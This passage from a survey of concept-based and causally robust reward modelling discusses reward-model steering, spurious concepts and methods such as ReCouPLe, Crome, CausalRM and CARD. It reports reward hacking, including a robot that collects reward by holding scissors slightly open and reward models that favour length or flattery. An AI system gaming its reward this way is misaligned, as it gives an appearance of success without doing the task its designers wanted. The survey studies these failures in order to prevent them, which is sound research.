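Adding one unit of agreement moved the reward by about 16% of the average reward difference (6.4) between the better and the worse response in pairs testing helpfulness. The curve for agreement was almost perfectly straight, which Nadaf considers strong evidence that the model represents this concept as a direction.

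The slopes may add little to what the alignments already show. Every slope in the table is between 2.8 and 3.0 times the alignment, which is roughly what the formula for r predicts if the direction enters close to the final calculation. Confidence and hedging are also near opposites, yet adding either one raises the reward, so the six directions may share some other property of the texts.

Nadaf also gave Skywork pairs of responses edited to differ mainly in one respect. Skywork scored the longer, more confident and more flattering versions lower, although steering along the directions for verbosity, confidence and agreement had raised the reward. Each comparison used only two or three pairs, and flattering agreement with a false claim isn't the same as agreement in general. Still, a designer might expect Skywork to reward flattery after seeing only the dose-response curves, but would expect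 the opposite after seeing only the edited texts.

A second reward model, ArmoRM, had much smaller slopes, at most 0.0079. Much of this gap comes from the scale of its rewards, which are roughly a hundred times smaller. One unit of the helpfulness direction changed Skywork's reward by about 13% of the average reward difference between better and worse responses in the helpfulness pairs, compared with about 10% for ArmoRM.

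Nadaf's main finding is about network components rather than concepts. The final activations are the sum of contributions from 64 components, so Nadaf could calculate how much each contributed to the reward. Nadaf also replaced each component's activations on the better response with those from the worse response, and measured how far the reward fell. Ranking the components by these two measures gave an average correlation of −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM. On one pair of responses, the last layers contributed most to the reward, but replacing the first layers' activations changed it most. This is probably because all later computation depends on the early layers, while other components can compensate for changes to a late one. The correlations come from one pair per category, but they show why calculating a concept's contribution isn't a substitute for intervening on it.

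None of this shows what an agent would learn from the reward. Nadaf proposes removing a concept such as agreement from w and training a language model on the edited reward, but hasn't yet run that experiment.

### Detecting a concept without relying on it

A model can represent a concept that has no influence on its output. Much research on shortcuts in image classifiers therefore separates *representation*, which researchers measure by how easily a probe can detect the concept, from *reliance*, which they can measure only by intervening. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a probe may find information that is functionally inactive in a late layer. Information may also affect the output before a simple probe can detect it.

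*Representation Is Not Reliance* shows how a concept can stay detectable after it stops being useful. The researchers used an automated method to find the visual patterns behind a shortcut that an image classifier had learned. The patterns predicted the correct answer in data with the shortcut, but much less well after a distribution shift. In a second model, trained without the shortcut, the same patterns remained easy to separate from others. They also became predictive again when the researchers restored the original distribution. Weakening the patterns changed how much the predictions depended on them.

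Designers therefore can't tell from a detector's accuracy whether its concept is still worth rewarding. The tutoring designers' detector could keep recognising "I understand" perfectly after the statement had stopped predicting who will pass.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) analyse many concepts together in *ICON Decomposition* because testing them one at a time adds another error: it also flags concepts that are merely correlated with the outcome or with each other.

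### Features that mostly recognised finished answers

Designers who look for a concept in a model's activations may find a different one. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) tried to find features that represent good reasoning. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on a language model's activations for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning.

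The researchers used the *silhouette score*, which is near 1 for clearly separate groups and near 0 for overlapping ones, to measure how well the two groups separate. The score was 0.79 for the features that best distinguished the groups, but the researchers had chosen those features using the same texts. With all the features, it was only 0.005. A standard sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not separate the groups, even using the 50 features that differed most between them.

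They then checked whether simpler properties of the texts could explain the difference. The table gives the chance that a classifier ranks a random high-reward solution above a random low-reward one, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Information available to the classifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Words and phrases in the full text | 0.84 |
| The same, without digits or signs of a finished answer | 0.83 |
| Length, completed reasoning section and boxed final answer | 0.70 |
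| Length only | 0.60 |

Of the high-reward solutions, 99% had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the others. Their median length was 1,211 words, compared with 453 for the others. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly reflect whether a solution is complete, not how good the reasoning is.

The evidence supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that a simple text classifier can find most of the difference without access to the model's activations. The result of 0.70 varied widely across parts of the test data. Removing signs of a finished answer hardly affected the classifier, so other words must carry much of the same information. A designer who rewarded these features as "good reasoning" might get longer solutions that look finished. Simple baselines such as length and formatting are easy to test, so they are worth checking before naming a feature.

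### Necessity, sufficiency and independence

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents CCW-Net, a method that is meant to make a model's output depend on the concepts it reports. CCW-Net adds a concept layer and a new output layer to an existing network. In a flight simulator, the concepts include climbing and diving. Each concept is represented by a *vector*, a short list of numbers, and the output depends only on these vectors. A vector's length indicates whether the concept is present, and its direction describes how it is present.

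Training encourages three properties:

- **Necessity:** If a concept is absent, replacing its vector with one for a present concept should not change the output.
- **Sufficiency:** Starting with all vectors at zero and adding the separate effects of the concepts that are present should give the expert's output.
- **Independence:** The separate effects of all concepts should add up to their combined effect.

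Rountree and colleagues exchanged concept vectors between similar situations and measured how much each exchange changed the output. In the flight simulator, the concepts that were present accounted for 94.5% of the effect. In an earlier system, CW-Net, they accounted for only 50.0%, although it recognised its two groups of concepts with accuracies of 91.2% and 98.2%. In another experiment with CCW-Net, making 10% of the concept labels wrong lowered the share from 97.3% to 71.6% but left concept accuracy almost unchanged. High concept accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the output depends on the right concepts.

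The new layers contributed more than the three criteria. The share in the flight simulator was already 88.1% without the criteria. In a test with 200 bird species, where no model was trained with the criteria, the share was 91.3% for CCW-Net and 41.6% for an ordinary concept bottleneck.

The criteria don't transfer directly to a concept reward. The sum w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … automatically satisfies independence, but it violates necessity for every concept with a non-zero weight, because turning on an absent concept should change the reward. More importantly, Rountree and colleagues limit their causal claims to the model's own output, and a reward can depend on "I understand" exactly as its designers describe and still produce worse teaching.

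### Information that bypasses the concepts

Re-scoring assumes that setting a concept to zero removes its influence. That holds if each concept is a single number, but many newer models represent concepts as vectors, which can carry additional information. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens to this information under distribution shift.

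Some leakage is useful. In one test, models had to identify bird species using only a quarter of the available concepts. An ordinary concept bottleneck was right 56.5% of the time. A model with concept vectors reached 74.4%, because the vectors could also carry information about the missing concepts.

The researchers then added noise to the images and corrected the concepts by hand. Once every concept was correct, the ordinary bottleneck did equally well on clean and noisy images, because it used the same fixed numbers for both. The model with concept vectors still did much worse on noisy images, because correcting a concept selected the right vector, but its contents still came from the noisy image. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this *leakage poisoning*.

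Their own model, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed vector plus an adjustment that depends on the image. It reduces the adjustment when the concept prediction is uncertain, which happens more often with unfamiliar images. On a noisy animal-recognition task with a tenth of the concepts, MixCEM was up to about 48 percentage points more accurate after corrections than the earlier model with concept vectors. It doesn't always recover the accuracy it has on clean images.

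The same leak could make an ablation of a concept reward misleading. Suppose a reward model represents "I understand" with a vector that also contains some information about the student's tone. The designers set the concept to "absent" in every transcript, but the reward still varies with tone. They might conclude that the reward never depended much on the statement, or that they had removed all of its influence when some remained. To check for a leak, they can hold each concept's value fixed across many different transcripts. If the reward still varies, it is receiving information by another route. CCW-Net's vectors could leak this way too, since their direction can carry information beyond the named concept.

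Removing a concept after training also fails if the detectors for other concepts have learned to encode its information. *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks through Intervention* warns of this problem in models whose concepts are incomplete or entangled, and combines removal with retraining.

### Concepts that hide each other

When two concepts carry the same information, removing only one may have no effect. Suppose the tutoring designers reward both "I understand" and "that makes sense", and students nearly always say both or neither. If the designers remove "I understand" and refit the weights on the human tutors' records, "that makes sense" gets the full weight of 0.4. The new program prompts students just as the old one did, and the pass rate stays at 45%. The same happens if they remove only "that makes sense". From either test, the designers might conclude that the concept they removed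 does no harm, but removing both would raise the pass rate to 55%.

Delfosse and colleagues saw a similar effect when they removed all the relations between objects. Agents with neural networks did noticeably worse in only one of nine Atari games, because the networks could recalculate distances from the objects' positions. Agents with decision trees did worse in six. In Pong, a neural network might therefore have recalculated the distance between the paddles if only that distance had been deleted. Deleting the opponent entirely prevented this.

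Removing a whole group can also show that its members contribute little together. *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that uses a reward to guide a language model's answers without retraining it. Accuracy on 100 reasoning problems was 73% with the full reward and between 71% and 75% when the researchers removed one of three components. Accuracy was also 73% with a reward for the outcome alone, which suggests that the small changes were not due to the remaining components making up for the missing one. With so few problems, the test could have missed a difference of several points, and the researchers did not test how the reward would affect training.

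Concepts can also depend on each other without being redundant. In the Atari game Skiing, Delfosse and colleagues first rewarded the agent for its position relative to a pair of flags, and it learned to stop between them. After they added a reward for speed, the agent skied through the flags and averaged −6,530 points, compared with −23,004 without either reward and −4,336 for a human player. If they had tested the flag reward alone, they would have rejected a concept that was useful in combination with the speed reward.

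Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten concepts have 1,023 possible groups to remove and each test requires a new training run. Designers can more realistically group concepts that usually occur together or that the agent can raise with the same action, then retrain without each group. If removing a group changes the true outcome, they can split it further.

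## Training concept rewards that hold under shift

Designers can try to train a reward to rely less on spurious concepts, instead of removing those concepts after training. Such training changes the reward itself, whereas the chi-squared penalty and potential-based shaping only limit the harm a bad reward can do.

More data of the same kind may not help a concept reward hold under shift. If the large boxes in the training data are always red, those data can't show whether people prefer large boxes or red ones. Training the reward model then requires other information, such as people's reasons, rewritten answers, assumptions about how the data arose, or policies trained on different rewards.

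### Reasons for a preference

The box example comes from *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026). Its method, ReCouPLe, learns from comparisons of robot trajectories that come with a short reason, such as "the cube is larger".

A frozen language model converts the reason into a list of numbers ψ and the description of the task into another list θ. A trainable network converts the trajectory into a list φ of the same length, and the reward is φ · θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

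φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

For example, if φ = (3, 4) and ψ = (1, 0), the part along the reason, φ∥, is (3, 0) and the remainder, φ⊥, is (0, 4). Each part contributes to the reward. Training makes the contribution of φ∥ predict which trajectory people preferred. The stricter of two versions also penalises any difference between the two trajectories in the contribution of φ⊥. A third term keeps φ∥ from accounting for the whole reward.

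The reason alone doesn't ensure that the network learns about size, because the network could learn to represent redness in the direction of "the cube is larger". In the experiments, the same reason applied to several tasks. The larger cube was always red when the robot had to pick it up or pull it, and always blue when the robot had to place or push it, so redness couldn't explain the preferences in all the tasks. If the larger cube had been red in every task, the reason would probably have helped much less.

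Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward ranked pairs of trajectories correctly. In another test, they swapped background colours that had gone along with good or bad behaviour. The table compares the stricter version of ReCouPLe with an ordinary reward model trained on the same tasks without reasons. The figures are averages over the tasks in each test:

| What changed | Input | Without reasons | ReCouPLe |
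|---|---|---|---|
| Cube colours, 2 tasks | Measurements | 71.0% | 88.0% |
| Cube colours, 4 tasks | Measurements | 86.4% | 87.8% |
| Cube colours, 2 tasks | Images | 42.0% | 84.7% |
| Cube colours, 4 tasks | Images | 70.5% | 98.5% |
| Background colours, 2 tasks | Images | 29.7% | 73.7% |

The gain is large with images but small with four tasks and direct measurements, where the variety of tasks had already removed most of the confusion. The less strict version, which only requires the reason to matter more than everything else, did better on backgrounds (84.7%). Those comparisons involved several reasons, so assuming the trajectories were otherwise equal was less realistic.

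Hwang and colleagues used the learned rewards to label recorded robot behaviour, then trained new policies on it. The policies trained with ReCouPLe succeeded more often than those trained with the other rewards when the cube colours were swapped, especially at picking and pulling. With four tasks, however, the stricter version had ranked pulling trajectories slightly less accurately than the ordinary reward model (86.0% against 90.7%), so ranking accuracy did not fully predict which reward was more useful. Hwang and colleagues report only ranking accuracy for the image tests. A policy trained on fixed records also has less opportunity to find and exploit errors in the reward than one that explores.

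#### If the reason is wrong

Hwang and colleagues assumed that the reasons were reliable and did not test mistaken ones. They did show that the wording of the reasons can vary. Replacing "the cube is larger" with 16 paraphrases, some of which also mentioned the colour, raised accuracy on swapped picking tasks from 82.0% to 86.7%. Giving reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons lowered accuracy to 78.3%, still well above the 54.0% of a model trained on that task alone without reasons.

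A reason that names the wrong feature is likely to do more harm than a missing reason. If people said "because the cube is red", training would fit their preferences using redness and penalise any contribution from size. The algebra tutor could fail in the same way, because an experienced teacher might honestly prefer a lesson "because the student said she understood", and the method would then strengthen the spurious concept.

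### Rewritten answers

Designers can also create the missing comparisons. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) present Crome, which trains a reward model on answers rewritten by a language model. They assume that the true reward depends only on the question and a few causal attributes of the answer, such as factual accuracy. They also assume that this relationship stays the same when other people write or judge the answers, while the reward's link with spurious attributes such as length may change.

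For each question, a language model lists the causal attributes. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one attribute while changing as little else as possible. For instance, if a student asks why the product of two negative numbers is positive, the language model might add a mistake to a correct explanation, and the reward model learns to prefer the original.

Rewriting an answer often changes other attributes too. A clearer explanation may be longer, so the reward model could still learn to prefer length. Crome therefore also pairs the same two answers with an unrelated question, such as one about the capital of Peru. Neither answer addresses the new question, so Crome labels the pair a tie, and the reward model learns to give both the same score. The designers don't need to know in advance which spurious attributes to look for.

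This relies on the reward model applying what it learns from the unrelated questions to relevant answers. It could instead learn to score all irrelevant answers equally and still prefer longer answers when they are relevant. The results suggest that at least some of what it learns does transfer. On the ranking benchmark RewardBench, Crome raised average accuracy by up to 5.4 percentage points, with gains of up to 13.2 points on safety and 7.2 on reasoning. Crome also improved results when the reward model chose the best of several answers.

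The procedure depends on the language model's list of causes. If that list for the algebra tutor included "the student expresses understanding", Crome would create pairs that trained the reward model to give higher scores when the student says they understand. Srivastava and colleagues' method does not require a list of spurious attributes, but a person or a model still has to identify the causal ones.

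#### Different criteria for different questions

An earlier method, CARMO (2024), deals with attributes that are useful only in some contexts. CARMO argues that reward models tend to latch on to surface features such as lists, so it has a language model write criteria for each question before scoring any answers. For example, a numbered list helps someone install a router but may get in the way of explaining why a proof works, so a reward model that gave lists the same weight everywhere would misjudge them in one of these cases.

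CARMO applies its criteria when it judges an answer. Srivastava and colleagues argue that such methods may not make the reward model itself more robust, and Crome instead builds the criteria for each question into the training data. In both cases, the criteria can adapt to the question but may still be wrong. A language model that mistakes a feature that merely accompanies good answers for what makes them good could repeat the error across many questions.

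### Separating causes from accompaniments

Other methods are designed to separate useful from spurious information inside the reward model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) introduces CausalRM, which does this without extra labels. CausalRM computes two lists from a language model's activations, one for causal factors and one for everything else. The reward depends only on the causal list.

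Three further parts shape the lists:

- A decoder reconstructs the original activations from both lists together, so that neither can simply go unused.
- A second predictor learns to tell from the non-causal list which answer people preferred, while training changes that list to make the prediction fail.
- A penalty limits how much information each list can hold.

It isn't clear why this should separate causes from other predictors. Suppose people usually preferred the longer answer in the training data. Length then helps the second predictor, so training pushes it out of the non-causal list. The decoder still needs it, so it has to go in the causal list. The second predictor thus helps to sort information by whether it predicts preferences in the training data, which spurious features also do. The main thing counteracting them is the penalty on the causal list.

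CausalRM nevertheless resisted a spurious phrase well. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, so when only one answer in a pair had the phrase, it was the preferred one about 94% of the time. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. On familiar kinds of dialogue, training with the phrase rather than without it lowered accuracy by 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM. InfoRM is an earlier method that also limits information but has no separate non-causal list, so the limit may explain much of the improvement.

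CausalRM also gave nearly the same average score to short and long solutions to math problems. But the test included only preferred solutions, so it can't show how the model would score a long, wrong solution relative to a short, correct one.

#### When the causal part is recoverable

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove what extra information would be enough. They assume that hidden factors generate each text and that the text in turn determines those factors. Some factors are spurious, and a *surrogate*, such as a label for whether a certain phrase is present, varies with them. The remaining factors are recoverable as a group if two further conditions hold:

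1. The factors to keep are statistically independent of the surrogate.
2. Every event that depends on the spurious factors has a different probability for at least two values of the surrogate.

"Recoverable" means that the method can find a list of numbers containing exactly the same information as the wanted factors. It doesn't separate or name the individual factors, so the result is not a set of readable concepts.

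The first condition is hard to meet when a spurious concept is also a sign of success. Suppose the surrogate for the algebra tutor is whether a student says "I understand". If good teaching makes students more likely to say it, teaching quality is not independent of the surrogate. Under the theorem, teaching quality would then be among the factors to discard.

Ng and colleagues also consider using several people's judgements when there is no surrogate. If one rater relies on factors 1 to 4 and another on factors 3 to 5, they share factors 3 and 4. The shared factors can be recovered if the texts and raters vary enough and each rater's reward is a weighted sum of the factors. They are the causal factors only if every rater uses all the causal factors and no spurious factor influences every rater. For example, if all the raters like long answers, length will look like a cause of quality.

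The experiments cover only the case with a surrogate. The researchers trained an autoencoder to separate the factors, then trained a reward model on the part it had kept, and called the method CARD. In one test, the phrase "Yes, you are right" usually accompanied correct answers in training but less often in the test data. In another, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size, and the researchers then gradually changed this link. The table shows the lowest accuracy that each model reached as the correlation varied:

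| Reward model | "Yes, you are right" | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| Penalty for depending on the known spurious feature (CRM) | 54% | 34% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

CARD was clearly more stable, but it beat random scores by only about 11 to 14 points. The first condition probably didn't hold exactly in the phrase test either, because correctness and the phrase were correlated in training. The theorem may therefore not explain the whole result. Ng and colleagues also point out that training the autoencoder on limited data introduces errors that the theorem doesn't cover.

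Both CausalRM and CARD look for causes of the label. If the label is a rating given straight after a lesson, they can at best find what causes good ratings, which may not be what helps students pass the later test.

### Learning causes from trained policies

In robotics, designers can more easily measure whether a reward leads to success at the task itself. In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) vary the weights in a reward, train a policy with each set and record how well it performs. This is close to the intervention that matters for a concept reward, because it shows what happens when an agent pursues the concept.

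Eureka and URDP use a language model to write a robot's reward as a computer program, then improve the program over several rounds of training and feedback. In one task, a robot had to open a pair of scissors, and the reward included a term for open scissors. The robot learned to collect the reward by holding the scissors slightly open, without finishing the task.

Across 20 simulated tasks, 10.4% of the reward functions from Eureka and 4.7% of those from URDP led to this kind of reward hacking, which the researchers call *specification gaming*. With another 21.2% of Eureka's reward functions and 12.6% of URDP's, the robot learned almost nothing. The researchers don't report these percentages for their own method, so the figures don't show how much it reduces specification gaming compared with the older systems.

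#### From weights to a causal diagram

The researchers collected about 140 reward functions from 14 tasks and tried 30 sets of weights for each function, which meant training 4,200 policies. In one example, when they raised the weight for grasping from 0.15 to 0.50 and kept the others fixed, the performance score rose from 0.19 to 0.42.

An existing model for causal discovery turns these results into a first diagram of how the reward components affect each other and the task score. The method then corrects the diagram using detailed records of the robot's movements. If s is the list of physical quantities at one moment, such as positions and contact forces, it predicts the next list as

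s′ = [M ⊙ (1 + T(s))] s

M is a table of lasting causal links, and T(s) adjusts their strength in the current situation, for example when a ball touches the hand. The method multiplies the two tables entry by entry (⊙), so T(s) can't create a link that is zero in M. Training reduces the prediction error, prevents circular links, and keeps M close to the first diagram where the evidence for that diagram was strong.

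For a new task, a language model receives the diagram as text and writes the reward. It must give zero weight to any component with no path to the task score.

#### Results and limits

On six tasks not used in pre-training, the robots trained with these rewards succeeded 85% of the time on average. This was comparable to URDP, which needed one to four rounds of search. When the language model had to guess the causal diagram from the task description, the average fell to 9%. This result is a reason for caution about methods such as Crome, which rely on a language model's judgement of causes, although judging the quality of an answer is a different problem from predicting the physics of a robot hand.

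The researchers also applied rewards from the method to recordings of a real robot performing three tasks under human control. The rewards scored a successful attempt higher than a failed one about 96% of the time, compared with 54% for rewards that a language model wrote without the diagram. The researchers did not train a policy on these rewards in the real world, so these results show only how well the rewards rank attempts.

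Pre-training took about 50 hours on eight specialised processors. The diagram can then be used for other tasks, but only if they involve the same physical quantities. It doesn't cover liquids or soft objects, for example.

Even a component with a path to the task score can be unsafe at some weights. In the earlier example, raising the weight for position from 0.2 to 0.5 increased the score from 0.42 to 0.46, but raising it to 0.8 lowered the score to 0.38. These are single results, and the difference may be partly chance. Still, the diagram gives each link one strength, so it can't represent an effect that changes direction. The term for open scissors shows the same problem, since the designers wanted the scissors opened.

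### Editing what a language model learns

Developers of language models may prefer to correct the preference data or the training signal they already have. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) proposes to look for concepts in the preference data first and then strengthen or weaken them during training. It treats four existing techniques as different ways of doing this. If developers wanted to weaken the link between "the student says 'I understand'" and a good lesson, they could use them as follows:

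- With data filtering, they remove comparisons in which the preferred lesson stands out mainly because of the statement.
- With *inoculation prompting*, they add an explicit request for the statement to the training prompts, so that the model learns to produce it on request and not as a general habit.
- With activation steering, they add the concept's direction to the model's activations during training, so that the model has less reason to learn it.
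- With reward shaping, they subtract the concept's contribution from the reward.

The calculation behind this treats the reward as a product of separate classifiers, one for each concept. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so developers can cancel a concept by removing its term. This requires the concepts to be sufficiently independent, an assumption stated in the paper. If they are not, cancelling "I understand" could leave the problem in "that makes sense", just as removing only one of them from the tutoring reward did.

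As one remedy, *Anatomy of Post-Training* suggests arranging concepts in a hierarchy and subtracting from each specific concept whatever a broader one already explains. Both statements might then fall under "the student expresses agreement", which developers could weaken as a whole. But the grouping doesn't show which concepts to weaken, so developers still need evidence from outside the preference data, such as test results.

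### Which rewards were used to train a policy

The methods with measured results differ in how hard anyone tried to maximise the new reward:

| Method | How the researchers used the reward |
|---|---|
| CARD | To rank existing texts |
| Crome | To rank answers and choose the best of several |
| ReCouPLe | To rank trajectories and train policies on fixed records |
| CausalRM | To rank answers and train language models by reinforcement learning |
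| Causal Reward World Models | To train simulated robots by reinforcement learning and rank recordings of a real one |

Choosing among finished answers is a much weaker test of a concept reward than training on it. Yeung and Ramaswamy's Countdown probe passed the selection test but failed when used for training.

The CausalRM experiments make the difference especially clear. Yang, Yang and colleagues used four reward models to train the same language model on mathematics. They then tested it on five sets of problems from outside the training data, on which it had answered 80.0% correctly before this training:

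| Reward model | Pairs of solutions ranked correctly | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 89.6% |

The first three reward models ranked solutions about equally well, but the language models trained on them ended up almost 39 points apart. A designer who saw only the ranking results would have had no warning about InfoRM. CausalRM was the best on both measures, but after training it led GoalRM by only 1.1 points, much less than its lead over the ordinary reward model.
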